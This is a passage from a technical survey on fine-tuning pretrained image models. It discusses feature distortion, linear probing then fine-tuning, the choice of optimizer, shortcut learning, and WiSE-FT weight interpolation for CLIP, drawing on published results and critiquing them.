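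Results on brain recordings also suggest that the effect of fine-tuning depends on the pretrained model. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning scored below a frozen probe in 28 of 109 conditions. EEGPT did worse with full fine-tuning in 19 of 24 conditions, with an average change of −5.1 points, while CBraMod improved in 19 of 25, by 5.9 points on average. The paper attributes EEGPT's losses to feature distortion, but it compares only accuracies, which cannot show what caused the drop.

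### The effect of the optimizer

The loss also depends on the optimizer. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies one learning rate to every parameter, so parameters with larger gradients move farther. AdamW divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradients, which evens out the movement across parameters.

*How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (Kumar, Shen and colleagues, 2022) compared SGD and AdamW on seven pretrained models and five shifted datasets, always starting from a randomly initialized head. With CLIP's ViT-B/16, SGD averaged 67.9 percent OOD accuracy and AdamW averaged 8.1 points more, while their ID accuracy differed by only 2.1 points. The first layer, which turns image patches into vectors, had much larger gradients than the rest of the network. Freezing that layer, which holds less than 1 percent of the parameters, raised SGD's OOD accuracy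 by 8.0 points, almost closing the gap with AdamW.

The head was equally random in all these runs, so it cannot explain the eight points. In controlled experiments with ResNets, the large first-layer gradients came mainly from pretraining with AdamW and then fine-tuning with SGD. Fine-tuning can evidently damage features from the input end of the network as well as from the head. This is consistent with the linear theory, which has only one layer below the head and so no counterpart to a first layer with unusually large gradients. A measured drop in performance may therefore have little to do with the mechanism in the theorems.

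### ImageNet-RIB and the largest pretraining sets

The largest losses were measured on ImageNet-RIB (Robustness Inheritance Benchmark). *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned a model on one of eight shifted versions of ImageNet and measured the change in its accuracy on the other seven. It repeated this with each of the eight as the training set and averaged the changes. The eight are the five sets described at the start, cartoon-like and drawing-like versions of ImageNet photographs, and a set with artificial noise, blur and weather.

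In the main experiments, every model had already been fine-tuned on ImageNet, so it came with a trained 1,000-class head. The table shows ViT-B/16 models that differ in their original pretraining data. LAION-2B contains about two billion captioned images from the web. The first column is the average accuracy on the eight sets, and each of the other two is that accuracy plus the average change from fine-tuning.

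| Pretraining data | Before | After SGD, learning rate 0.001 | After AdamW, learning rate 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 42.7 | 44.0 | 44.4 |
| OpenAI's 400 million image–text pairs | 60.6 | 22.6 | 54.9 |
| LAION-2B | 61.5 | 23.4 | 56.7 |

After fine-tuning with SGD, the models that had initially been the most robust were the least robust, about 20 points below the model pretrained only on ImageNet. A model pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k started with similar accuracy, 57.8 percent, but lost only 5.5 points. Among smaller CLIP models with heads made from class names, the loss grew with the amount of pretraining data, from 7.3 points for 100 million images to 23.8 for 400 million and 33.0 for two billion.

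None of these models had a random head, so a random head cannot be the cause. Consistent with this, training the head first (LP-FT) made almost no difference to the LAION-2B model, which lost 37.1 points with LP-FT and 38.1 without. The model lost 2.0 points with linear probing alone, so updating the features did cause the damage.

But the damage looks like a general loss of ability, usually called catastrophic forgetting. It extends to new data of the familiar kind, whereas in the theory a distorted model improves on familiar data and gets worse on the rest. Hwang and colleagues also fine-tuned the LAION-2B model on ImageNet's own validation images, which it learned to classify almost perfectly, but its accuracy on ImageNet-V2, which closely imitates those images, fell from 75.6 to 59.4 percent. The small size of the fine-tuning sets contributes to the damage. When they fine-tuned a LAION-2B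 model on subsets of ImageNet's training data, accuracy on ImageNet and on the shifted sets fell most with the smallest subsets. The ImageNet experiments of Kumar and colleagues, by contrast, used over a million training images.

Hwang and colleagues also looked for the damage inside the network. In the models with the largest pretraining sets, one layer in the sixth block changed especially strongly. Freezing it during fine-tuning increased the loss from 38.1 to 50.1 points, so here too the harm did not originate where the representation changed most.

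The last column of the table shows that the loss for LAION-2B shrank to 4.8 points with AdamW and a learning rate of 0.00001, a common choice for CLIP models. The model still reached 99.7 percent on its fine-tuning data. Both changes were needed, since the model lost 56.1 points with AdamW at the higher rate, and smaller steps with SGD mostly postponed the loss. With both changes, the LAION-2B model ended as the most robust of the three, although, as Hwang and colleagues emphasise, the models with the largest pretraining sets still lost the most. Whether large-scale pretraining leaves a model less robust after fine-tuning therefore depends on the training recipe.

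In the same experiments, a head made from class names did not prevent the harm under SGD. A LAION-2B model with such a head fell from 53.5 to 16.1 percent on the shifted sets. With AdamW at the low learning rate, three CLIP models with these heads lost between 0.9 and 2.6 points. A good head therefore does not protect a model from a destructive training recipe, and the AdamW recipe leaves only a small loss for any other remedy to recover in this benchmark.

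## Why training the head first helps

LP-FT had the highest average accuracy in Kumar and colleagues' ten-shift comparison. According to their theory, this is because a probed head is already close to the right one, so fine-tuning changes the features less. Linear probing also lowers the training error from which fine-tuning starts, makes the head's weights much larger, determines which features the head relies on while those features are still intact, and allows a smaller learning rate afterwards. Each of these effects could account for some of the benefit, and they lead to different advice.

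### The error left when fine-tuning starts

Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *How to Prepare Your Task Head for Finetuning*, begin with how far a single training step moves the features. Let z be the feature vector of an image, p the list of probabilities that the model gives to the classes, and e the correct label, written as a list with 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. With a linear head V, learning rate γ and N training images, one step changes the features of image j by approximately

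Δzⱼ = (γ/N) Σₙ κ(j,n) · Vᵀ · (eₙ − pₙ)

The last factor, e − p, is the model's error on training image n. The head turns that error into a direction in feature space, and κ(j,n) measures how strongly a change made for image n carries over to image j. In the linear network of the distortion theorems, κ is the dot product xⱼ·xₙ, which is zero when xⱼ is orthogonal to the training data.

Ren and colleagues call e − p the "energy" of the update. Their first proposition is that the average distance the features move during fine-tuning is at most a constant times the average initial length of e − p. The proof relies on approximations, and they describe the bound as loose. With ten classes and a head of zeros, every class gets probability 0.1 and e − p has length 0.95. A probe that gives the right class probability 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly cuts this to 0.105, one ninth as much.

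On this account, LP-FT preserves features because, after probing, little error remains to change them during fine-tuning. This helps only if the features already suit the task. If they need to adapt, some error has to remain, so Ren and colleagues recommend stopping the probe before it converges and tuning the number of probing epochs. The table shows test accuracy, in percent, for four of their ten combinations of pretraining and task.

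| Pretraining, then task | Training accuracy of the probe | No probing | 200 epochs of probing | Tuned number of epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (MoCo), Flowers | 59.7 | 77.0 | 84.9 | 86.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (labelled), Flowers | 7.0 | 60.7 | 44.0 | 63.7 |
| ImageNet (labelled), STL-10 | 96.3 | 97.5 | 97.4 | 97.7 |
| ImageNet (MoCo), CIFAR-100 | 56.4 | 80.4 | 83.7 | 83.8 |

The tuned column is the highest in every row, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ren and colleagues used validation accuracy to pick the number of epochs from a range that included 0 and 200. Tuning could hardly do worse than either. It gained 2 to 3 points on Flowers and almost nothing in the last two rows. The test images also all come from the same source as the training images, so the table doesn't measure robustness to distribution shift.

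The second row is also hard to explain with the energy account. After 200 epochs, the probe classified only 7 percent of its training images correctly, which left plenty of error to move the features. Fine-tuning should then have adapted them about as freely as it did without probing, yet final accuracy was 17 points lower. Some other property of the probed head must have caused the drop.

A better test of the account uses label smoothing, which replaces the 1 in each label with a slightly smaller number and shares the difference among the classes. Ren and colleagues trained a probe on smoothed labels and then fine-tuned on ordinary ones. On STL-10, the probe's training accuracy was 100 percent with or without smoothing, but smoothing left a gap between its probabilities and the ordinary labels. The squared distance that features moved rose from 6.7 to 9.3, and validation accuracy rose from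 97.6 to 97.9 percent. Smoothing the labels in both stages closed the gap and brought the distance down to 7.4. Since the probe's accuracy never changed, the gap probably caused the extra movement.

Ren and colleagues also reversed the procedure, using ordinary labels for the probe and smoothed labels for fine-tuning. Features then moved furthest of all, by 13.9, and validation accuracy fell to 97.0 percent. The error now pushed the features towards less confident answers. The distance features move therefore does not determine whether the movement helps, although all these differences in accuracy are below one point.

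Probing can also leave too much error if a linear head cannot fit the task. On a dataset of sketches, replacing the linear head with a two-layer one raised the probe's training accuracy from 78 to 95 percent. Features then moved slightly less during fine-tuning, and validation accuracy rose from 61.5 to 63.8 percent. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the resulting advice to start with a linear head, try several lengths of probing, and use a larger head only if the linear one fits poorly.

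A newer result shows what a low initial error can and cannot guarantee. For squared error, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, prove that after training for time t the weights θ satisfy

‖θₜ − θ₀‖ ≤ 2L · ‖f₀(X) − Y‖ · (1 − e^(−λt))/λ

Here ‖f₀(X) − Y‖ is the initial error on the training data, L limits how fast the outputs can change with the weights, and λ is the strength of a penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, and as λ goes to zero the last factor becomes the training time t. The initial error then limits how fast the weights can move, but the total distance can keep growing as long as training continues. This fits Boursier and Flammarion's finding that LP-FT only delays distortion, so a probed head may protect features mainly in short runs.

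### The size of the head

Probing also makes the head larger. Tomihari and Sato, in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, argue that this alone reduces how far features have to move. Their tool is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which treats the network's output as a linear function of small changes to its weights. Under this approximation, a training step on example xᵢ with error δᵢ = eᵢ − pᵢ changes the output for another input x by

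η · Θ(x, xᵢ) · δᵢ

where η is the learning rate and Θ is the kernel. To compute Θ, one takes each weight, multiplies its effect on the output for x by its effect on the output for xᵢ, and adds up the products. Some of the weights belong to the head and the others to the feature extractor g, so the sum splits into two parts:

Θ = P + F

P(x, xᵢ) = (g(x)·g(xᵢ) + 1) · I

F(x, xᵢ) = V · K(x, xᵢ) · Vᵀ

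P comes from training the head. A head weight affects the output in proportion to the feature it multiplies, so P depends on the features and not on the head's current values. (I is the identity matrix, and the 1 comes from the head's constant term.) F comes from training the features, and K is the features' own kernel. The head appears twice in F because the error passes back through the head to reach the features, and the change in the features then passes forward through the head to reach the output. The change in the features is η · K · Vᵀ · δᵢ, which contains the head only once.

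If the head becomes ten times larger while the error and the learning rate stay the same, one step moves the features ten times as far but changes the output a hundred times as much. The features therefore need to move only a tenth as far to produce a given change in the output.

This reduction depends on training with smaller steps or stopping sooner. If the learning rate and number of steps are fixed, the same formula implies that the features move further when the head is larger. Tomihari and Sato's explanation therefore includes the smaller learning rate that LP-FT normally uses.

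The head's weights grow during probing because of cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, which is −log of the probability given to the right class. Once the head classifies an image correctly, scaling up all its weights raises that probability and lowers the loss. Probing can lower the loss only by changing the head, while full fine-tuning can also move the features of different classes apart.

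Tomihari and Sato measured how much the head grows in RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on small text-classification datasets. On the CB dataset, probing increased the norm of the head (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) from 0.95 to 24.8, while full fine-tuning left it at 0.96. If the quadratic rule held exactly, a head 26 times larger would make F about 680 times larger, and the measured factor was about 520. The part of the initial output change that came through the features was about a fifth as large as the whole change in full fine-tuning, but made up practically all of it in LP-FT.

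This seems to contradict the two-input regression example, where starting with too large a head made the feature shrink by 45 percent. There, doubling the head also doubled the output, and training had to correct the resulting error. Classification is less sensitive to the head's scale, because multiplying every class score by the same positive number leaves the highest-scoring class unchanged.

Tomihari and Sato tested the effect directly by rescaling the head just before fine-tuning. Heads with larger norms almost always led to smaller feature changes, whether the head was random or probed. The random heads best separate the effect of norm from that of initial error. Enlarging a random head makes its wrong guesses more confident, which increases the initial error. If error alone controlled feature changes, the features should have moved further, but they moved less. Norm isn't the whole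 explanation either, because probed heads led to smaller changes than random heads of the same norm.

Head size may also explain the Flowers result. A head can grow even while it fits the training data badly, and fine-tuning would then adapt the poor features less. Checking this would require knowing the norms of those heads.

A large head worsens calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, because it pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1. A calibrated model is right on 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence. On RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was only slightly larger for LP-FT than for full fine-tuning (21.7 points compared with 21.2), but the largest gap at any confidence level was 64.0 points compared with 53.1.

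Temperature scaling corrects much of this. It divides every class score by one number T, fitted on validation data, which amounts to shrinking the head after training and leaves the predicted classes unchanged. The average gap fell to 5.5 points for LP-FT and 5.1 for full fine-tuning, and the largest gap fell to 13.9 and 25.9 points, respectively. A T fitted to in-distribution data may still be wrong for shifted data.

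The whole kernel argument is an approximation around the starting weights, and Tomihari and Sato model fine-tuning as a single epoch. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues point out that ordinary fine-tuning does not always keep the weights close enough to their starting values for such a linear model to hold.

### Shortcuts in the training data

Preserving features helps little if the head relies on the wrong ones. Neural networks tend to rely on the simplest features that predict the label, even when those features are unreliable. This tendency is called simplicity bias, and Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) argue in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation Using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* that a fine-tuning method has to limit it as well as distortion.

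The main experiment by Trivedi and colleagues uses "dominoes", images that join a CIFAR-10 photograph to a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset. The photograph determines the label, but each class also has its own digit, so a bird, for example, usually comes with a 2. The digit matches the photograph in 95, 99 or 100 percent of the training images. The test images pair photographs from STL-10 with random digits, so a model that relies on the digit does badly. The table shows accuracy in percent, and guessing would score about 10.

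| Matching digits in training | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 79.1 | 60.2 | 84.2 | 18.2 |
| 99% | 78.6 | 36.3 | 78.1 | 12.0 |
| 100% | 77.0 | 27.0 | 75.5 | 10.6 |

Full fine-tuning scored about 98 percent or more on the STL-10 photographs when the digits matched, so its low scores here come from following the digit. The linear theory doesn't cover this failure because it includes no misleading feature that predicts the training labels. LP-FT avoided most of the problem. Its second stage improved on the probe when 95 percent of the digits matched, but made the model rely slightly more on the digits at 99 and 100 percent.

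The probe probably did well because its network was pretrained on ImageNet, so its features represent objects much better than handwritten digits. The result reverses on Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds where the shortcut is the background, which usually matches the bird during training but not in the OOD test. In Kumar and colleagues' later study of SGD and AdamW, a probe on CLIP's features scored only 60.4 percent on the OOD images, while full fine-tuning with AdamW scored 71.9 and LP-FT with AdamW scored 68.2. CLIP's features presumably represent water and woodland well, so a probe can learn this shortcut too, and LP-FT then starts fine-tuning from a head that already uses it.

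Trivedi and colleagues tried three modified probes that make a single simple feature harder to rely on:

- Virtual adversarial training finds the small change to a feature vector that most alters the probe's prediction, and penalises the alteration.
- Uncertainty-driven perturbation shifts each feature vector to where the probe is least certain and trains on the result.
- A soup of probes averages the weights of several sparse linear heads.

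On the dominoes, each modification followed by fine-tuning raised random-digit accuracy by at least 2 points over ordinary LP-FT. Applying the first two during fine-tuning gave accuracy up to 4 points lower than applying them during probing. Trivedi and colleagues explain that once the head depends on the digit, the gradients may no longer reach the features that describe the photograph.

On real photographs, virtual adversarial training of the probe raised OOD accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.8 to 89.0 percent but hardly changed it on Living-17 and DomainNet. Trivedi and colleagues measured feature change with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that is 1 for identical representations and ignores rotation and overall scale. On CIFAR-10, the similarity between pretrained and fine-tuned features was 0.79 with the ordinary probe and 0.78 with the modified one, so less distortion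 cannot explain the 2.2-point gain. Less use of shortcuts might explain it, but testing this would require a known shortcut like the digits, which CIFAR-10 lacks.

CIFAR-10 also shows that preserving more of the features can make a model worse in several ways at once.

| CIFAR-10 | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy (percent) | 91.4 | 95.4 | 94.4 |
| OOD accuracy, STL-10 and CIFAR-10.1 (percent) | 81.9 | 87.5 | 86.8 |
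| Accuracy under noise, blur and similar corruptions (percent) | 69.1 | 74.3 | 69.2 |
| Accuracy under adversarial changes (percent) | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| OOD calibration error (points) | 13.0 | 7.7 | 11.4 |
| Detection of images from no known class (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Similarity to pretrained features | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

On CIFAR-10, which needed the largest change to the features of the three datasets, full fine-tuning changed them most and did best on every measure of performance. This agrees with Ren and colleagues' view that preserving features is right only when they already suit the task. On Living-17, where little change was necessary, LP-FT beat full fine-tuning by 11 points on OOD accuracy and by 4 under corruption. Its calibration error was lower than full fine-tuning's on ID images (2.2 points compared with 11.3) but higher on OOD images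 (12.6 compared with 7.1).

### Learning rates and the first layer

The CKA scores don't establish that a probed head protects features, because the learning rate used for LP-FT was so small that the features would have barely changed with almost any head. On DomainNet, the similarity to the pretrained features was 0.92 after LP-FT and 0.61 after full fine-tuning. But Trivedi and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0003 for full fine-tuning and 0.0000003 for LP-FT, a thousand times smaller. In LP-FT they also froze the parameters of the batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations inside the network.

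LP-FT reportedly needed small learning rates and frozen normalisation to perform acceptably on Living-17 and DomainNet. This suggests that probing first may also help for a more practical reason, by making very small learning rates workable. A network with a random head has yet to learn the task and would probably make little progress at such low rates, whereas a probed network already performs well and needs only to improve.

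The choice of optimizer matters for a similar reason. Kumar and colleagues traced the 8-point gap between SGD and AdamW on CLIP's ViT-B/16 to large gradients in the first (embedding) layer. Before fine-tuning began, that layer's gradient was about five times as large as those of other layers.

Several checks support this diagnosis. Freezing the embedding layer closed nearly all of the gap for SGD but did not help AdamW, which is expected if AdamW already protects that layer. Reducing the learning rate fivefold in that layer alone raised SGD from 67.9 percent to 75.0 percent. AdamW also differs from SGD in using weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, but adding it to SGD left the result at 67.8 percent.

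Kumar and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a probed head. The figures are average OOD accuracies, in percent, over five datasets.

| Optimizer | Random head | Probed head |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 67.9 | 75.0 |
| AdamW | 76.0 | 75.7 |
| SGD with frozen embedding layer | 75.9 | 77.5 |

Probing first added 7.1 points with SGD, 1.6 with SGD and a frozen embedding layer, and nothing with AdamW. This suggests that a random head doesn't do most of the damage on its own, because if it did, probing should help with every optimizer. Most of LP-FT's gain under SGD overlaps with the gain from changing the optimizer or freezing the first layer. The energy formula suggests a reason for this overlap. The error e − p passes back through every layer, so a probed head that reduces it also reduces the oversized gradients near the input.

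The table supports only a rough conclusion. Nearly half of the gain under SGD comes from DomainNet, where the score with a random head was 72.8 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of ±18 points. The runs with a probed head also used learning rates a tenth as large, so the head is not the only difference between the columns. A clean test would vary the head's direction, its size and the learning rate independently, but these comparisons tend to change two of them together.

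### CLIP without a random head

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned their main CLIP model on ImageNet starting from its zero-shot head, which is built from class names. ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.6 to 86.2 percent, but average accuracy on the five shifted test sets fell from 73.4 to 68.6 percent. Fine-tuning therefore harmed robustness even without a random head, as it did on ImageNet-RIB.

Training only the linear head, with the features fixed, also lowered accuracy on shifted data slightly, to 72.6 percent. Adapting the head to ImageNet can therefore account for roughly 0.8 points of the loss. The other 4 points appear only when the feature extractor is trained too.

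This is strong evidence that the random head is not the sole cause, but initial error could still contribute. The zero-shot head misclassifies nearly a quarter of ImageNet's test images, while a linear head trained on the same features classifies 85.2 percent correctly, so fine-tuning from the zero-shot head still starts with considerable error. Linear probing first would remove some of it. How much that helps is uncertain, since LP-FT reduced the LAION-2B model's loss on ImageNet-RIB by only one point out of 38.

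The learning rate had a large effect on robustness even with the same starting head. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/16 for ten epochs at rates of 0.00003 and 0.000003. ImageNet accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, but accuracy under distribution shift differed by as much as 8 points. Someone choosing between the two rates by ImageNet accuracy would see almost no sign of this difference.

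For CLIP, the direction in which features move also matters. A zero-shot classifier scores an image by multiplying its features with the text features of the class captions, so movement that leaves those products unchanged does not harm it. *Lipsum-FT* (2024) therefore penalises changes in the products of image features with text features, while letting the image features move in other ways. A measure of total movement, such as the one Ren and colleagues bound, does not distinguish between these two kinds of change.

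## Interpolating between pretrained and fine-tuned weights

Starting from CLIP's class-name head did not stop fine-tuning from lowering accuracy on shifted images by almost five points. Wortsman and colleagues leave the fine-tuning as it is and repair the model afterwards. Their method, WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning), has two steps. The first is ordinary fine-tuning of the zero-shot model, which turns its parameters θ₀ into θ₁. The second is a weighted average of the two sets of parameters, taken number by number:

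θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Setting α to 0 gives the pretrained model and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Values in between give a single network of the same size, so running it takes no more compute than running either of them, and trying another α requires no further training.

### Averaging weights and averaging outputs

If fine-tuning changed only the head, both models compute the same features g(x), and the averaged model's score for a class is

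((1 − α)v₀ + αv₁)·g(x) = (1 − α) v₀·g(x) + α v₁·g(x)

The right-hand side is the average of both models' scores, which is an ordinary ensemble, a much older technique. In the head-only case, WiSE-FT is therefore just a way to get the ensemble's output with less computation.

The equality fails once the features change too, because the head multiplies the features. In a network with one feature weight b and one head weight v, the output is vbx, and the two kinds of average differ by

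output of averaged weights − average of outputs = −α(1 − α)(v₁ − v₀)(b₁ − b₀)x

The difference contains the product of the changes in the two layers, so it is tiny when fine-tuning changes both layers only slightly. In a deep network with many layers and nonlinear activations, nothing guarantees that it stays small.

### Results on CLIP

The table gives accuracy in percent for CLIP's ViT-L/14 after Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned all its layers on ImageNet. The last column is the average accuracy on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

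| α | ImageNet | Five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| 0.2 | 83.2 | 76.7 |
| 0.35 | 85.7 | 77.4 |
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |
| 0.65 | 87.1 | 75.5 |
| 0.8 | 86.9 | 73.3 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 86.2 | 68.6 |

(Radford and colleagues' own evaluation of the zero-shot model gave 76.2 and 73.3.)

At α = 0.5, the averaged model beat both original models on ImageNet and on all five shifted sets. Its largest gains over the fine-tuned model were on the sets where fine-tuning had done the most harm, with accuracy rising from 65.4 to 79.9 percent on ImageNet-A and from 79.8 to 89.4 percent on ImageNet-R. Giving the pretrained weights only a one-fifth share in the average (α = 0.8) brought shifted accuracy back to the zero-shot level and slightly raised ImageNet accuracy.

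When only the head is trained, interpolation amounts to an ordinary ensemble. In this version of the experiment, averaging the trained and zero-shot heads equally gave 83.7 percent accuracy on ImageNet and raised accuracy under distribution shift from 72.6 to 75.9 percent, within a point of interpolating the whole network. Doing so mainly improved ImageNet accuracy, by about 3 points.

The gains extend beyond ImageNet. With α = 0.5, interpolation improved accuracy under distribution shift over plain fine-tuning by 3.5 points on satellite images, 6.2 on wildlife camera photographs, about 2 on two near-replicas of CIFAR-10, and 9.0 and 23.2 on two sets of video frames. In-distribution accuracy fell by at most 0.3 points. On seven standard classification tasks, including ImageNet, it rose by 0.6 to 2.8 points, even though plain fine-tuning trains directly for that accuracy.

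Wortsman and colleagues also report 87.1 percent on ImageNet and 77.4 percent on the shifted average with an "optimal α", which they picked separately for each figure by looking at the test scores. The two figures therefore come from different models, with α around 0.65 and 0.35, and finding the second required labelled shifted data. The results for α = 0.5 are a fairer guide, though the recommendation to use 0.5 also came from these experiments.

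Interpolation also makes the choice of learning rate less critical. Rates that give almost the same accuracy on ImageNet can differ by up to 8 points under shift. On CLIP's ViT-B/16, raising the rate from 0.0000001 to 0.00003 raised ImageNet accuracy by 5 points but lowered accuracy under shift by 8. Wortsman and colleagues took the model trained at 0.00003 and varied the interpolation coefficient α. This gave combinations of ImageNet and shifted accuracy as good as or better than any they could reach by changing the learning rate, the number of epochs or other settings. The only other method that did as well also averages weights, keeping a running average throughout training.

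### Why the averaged network works at all

Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually produces a network that performs poorly. For example, a network with two ReLU units can compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. Swapping the two units changes the order of the weights but not the function. Averaging the original with the swapped copy makes each incoming weight the average of 1 and −1, which is 0, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input. Networks trained from different random initializations have this problem across many units, and interpolating between them gives accuracy no better than chance.

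Two models are linearly mode connected if accuracy stays high all along the straight line between their parameters. Wortsman and colleagues cite Neyshabur and colleagues, who fine-tuned the same pretrained model twice and found that the two resulting models were connected in this way, presumably because a shared starting point keeps corresponding units in the same positions. The same finding underlies the averaging of several fine-tuned models.

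For CLIP, Wortsman and colleagues checked a version of the property that allows for endpoints of different accuracy:

accuracy at θ(α) ≥ (1 − α) · accuracy at θ₀ + α · accuracy at θ₁

The right-hand side of the inequality is the accuracy expected from sending a random fraction α of the images to the fine-tuned model and the rest to the pretrained one, without averaging any weights. The inequality held for every value of α tested on ImageNet and its five shifted versions. At α = 0.5, the right-hand side is 81.4 percent on ImageNet and 71.0 percent on average across the shifted versions, and the averaged model exceeded it by more than 5 points in both cases.

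Connectivity explains why accuracy doesn't collapse between the endpoints, but not why it should peak there, since constant accuracy along the path would also satisfy the definition. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), which interpolates between two fine-tuned motion models, assumes connectivity and derives a limit on how much performance interpolation can lose, but this doesn't explain a gain either. Neyshabur and colleagues conjectured that averaging might land nearer the centre of a low-loss basin, but they were comparing two models fine-tuned on the same data. Zero-shot CLIP seems unlikely to lie on the edge of the same ImageNet basin as its fine-tuned version, because it misclassifies nearly a quarter of ImageNet.

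Feature distortion doesn't predict the peak either. In the earlier two-input example, the fine-tuned network predicted 0.786 at the unfamiliar input instead of 1. Averaging its weights equally with those of the linear probe gives 0.893 there and 1.01 on the training input, which undoes half of the damage with almost no loss of accuracy on the training input. But the average is still worse than the probe on the unfamiliar input, whereas the averaged CLIP model beat the zero-shot model on all five shifted sets. Undoing distortion can explain a recovery up to the pretrained level, but the improvement beyond that level needs another explanation.

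### Complementary errors

An ensemble can beat its members if they make different mistakes. Wortsman and colleagues tested for such differences in the head-only case, where averaging the weights produces an ensemble. They counted the images on which two classifiers disagreed and one was right. There were more such images for the zero-shot and trained heads than for two heads trained on different halves of ImageNet.

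Combining models that make different mistakes helps only if the correct model tends to determine the prediction when they disagree. Wortsman and colleagues measured confidence as the gap between a classifier's highest and second-highest scores. The trained head was more confident on ImageNet, and the zero-shot head was more confident under distribution shift. On the shifted sets other than ImageNet-V2, the zero-shot head also won more disagreements than it lost. Each model thus had the most influence on the data where it performed better.

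This account works less well for a fully fine-tuned network. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, fine-tuned all of CLIP's ViT-B/16 and sorted test images by which models classified them correctly. On the ImageNet-R images that exactly one of the two original models got right, the averaged model scored lower than the better of the two. Its overall gain on ImageNet-R came from images that both original models got wrong.

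Some of those corrections could be luck, since averaging weights disturbs a network in unpredictable ways. To allow for this, Lin and colleagues counted the opposite cases, in which both models were right and the averaged model was wrong. These cases made up about 0.5 percent of every dataset, much less than the corrections, especially under distribution shift.

They explain the corrections with an example. Suppose the classes are dog, cow and camel, and the test image shows a dog with brown fur standing on grass. In the training data, cows stood on grass and camels had brown fur. One model uses shape and background, scores the classes 0.4, 0.6 and 0, and answers "cow". The other uses shape and fur, scores them 0.4, 0 and 0.6, and answers "camel". The average scores are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the combined answer is "dog". Averaging corrects the error because shape supports "dog" in both models,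 while background and fur each mislead only one.

Their theory extends this to many features. Each spurious feature agrees with the label in training, but under shift it takes a random one of three values with probability p. Suppose two models each use two reliable features and three spurious ones, with no features in common. The spurious features outweigh the reliable ones only if all three point to the same wrong class, which for a given wrong class has probability (p/3)³, or 2.7 percent when p is 0.9. The average of the two models has four reliable features and six spurious ones, so at least five of the six must point to that class, which has a probability of about 1.1 percent. The averaged model is more robust here even though it uses more spurious features than either original model.

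The theory also suggests why averaging weights can beat averaging outputs. If both models use the same feature, averaging the weights strengthens it in both the feature extractor and the head, so it counts four times as much as a feature that only one model uses. With averaged outputs, it counts only twice as much. The extra emphasis on shared features helps when most of them are reliable and hurts when most are spurious.

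The direct test of the theory used handwritten digits surrounded by 32 coloured patches. In training, every patch's colour matched the digit. When each patch took a random colour with probability 0.7 at test time, two networks scored 71.1 and 71.8 percent, and averaging their outputs gave 78.6. When all the patches were copies of one another, leaving a single spurious feature, averaging helped little. This is good evidence that different spurious features can cancel out. But the experiment averaged the outputs of two networks trained on the same data from different random starts, rather than the weights of a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version. For CLIP, the evidence that the pretrained and fine-tuned models use different features comes mainly from heat maps of the image regions that influence their answers. Nobody has counted CLIP's spurious features or shown that the features the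 two models share are mostly reliable.

Lin and colleagues also found that the fully fine-tuned model was overconfident under shift. On ImageNet-A, its average confidence was above 70 percent, but it was right only 37 percent of the time. This conflicts with the idea that each model is more confident where it is stronger, although the head-only experiment used a different measure of confidence. An overconfident model has too much influence in the average, so before interpolating they made the fine-tuned model less confident using label smoothing and Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. Average accuracy on the five shifted sets rose from 63.0 to 64.9 percent.

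Those training methods also improved the fine-tuned model itself, from 53.8 to 56.6 percent, which could have explained the extra gain. To check, Lin and colleagues divided the ordinary fine-tuned model's weights by a constant before averaging. This nearly matched the improved method, so most of the extra gain probably came from balancing the two models' confidence.

Models partway through fine-tuning may also have abilities that neither endpoint has. Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026), in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tracked models like CLIP as they trained on photographs of birds. In one run, success at matching unfamiliar species to descriptions that didn't name them rose from about 14 percent to between 15.6 and 17.7 percent, then fell almost to where it began. Comparing only the first and last models would have missed the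 gain. It is unknown whether a straight line between those models' weights passes near a model with this gain.

### The pretrained model needs a usable head

WiSE-FT averages two complete classifiers, so the pretrained model must already be a complete classifier. In the two-input example, fine-tuning started from an untrained head of v = 0. Averaging the fine-tuned network with that starting point gives 0.45 on the training input and 0.39 on the unfamiliar one, but the correct output for both is 1. The outputs are too low even though the pretrained features were perfect, because the untrained head makes up half of the average.

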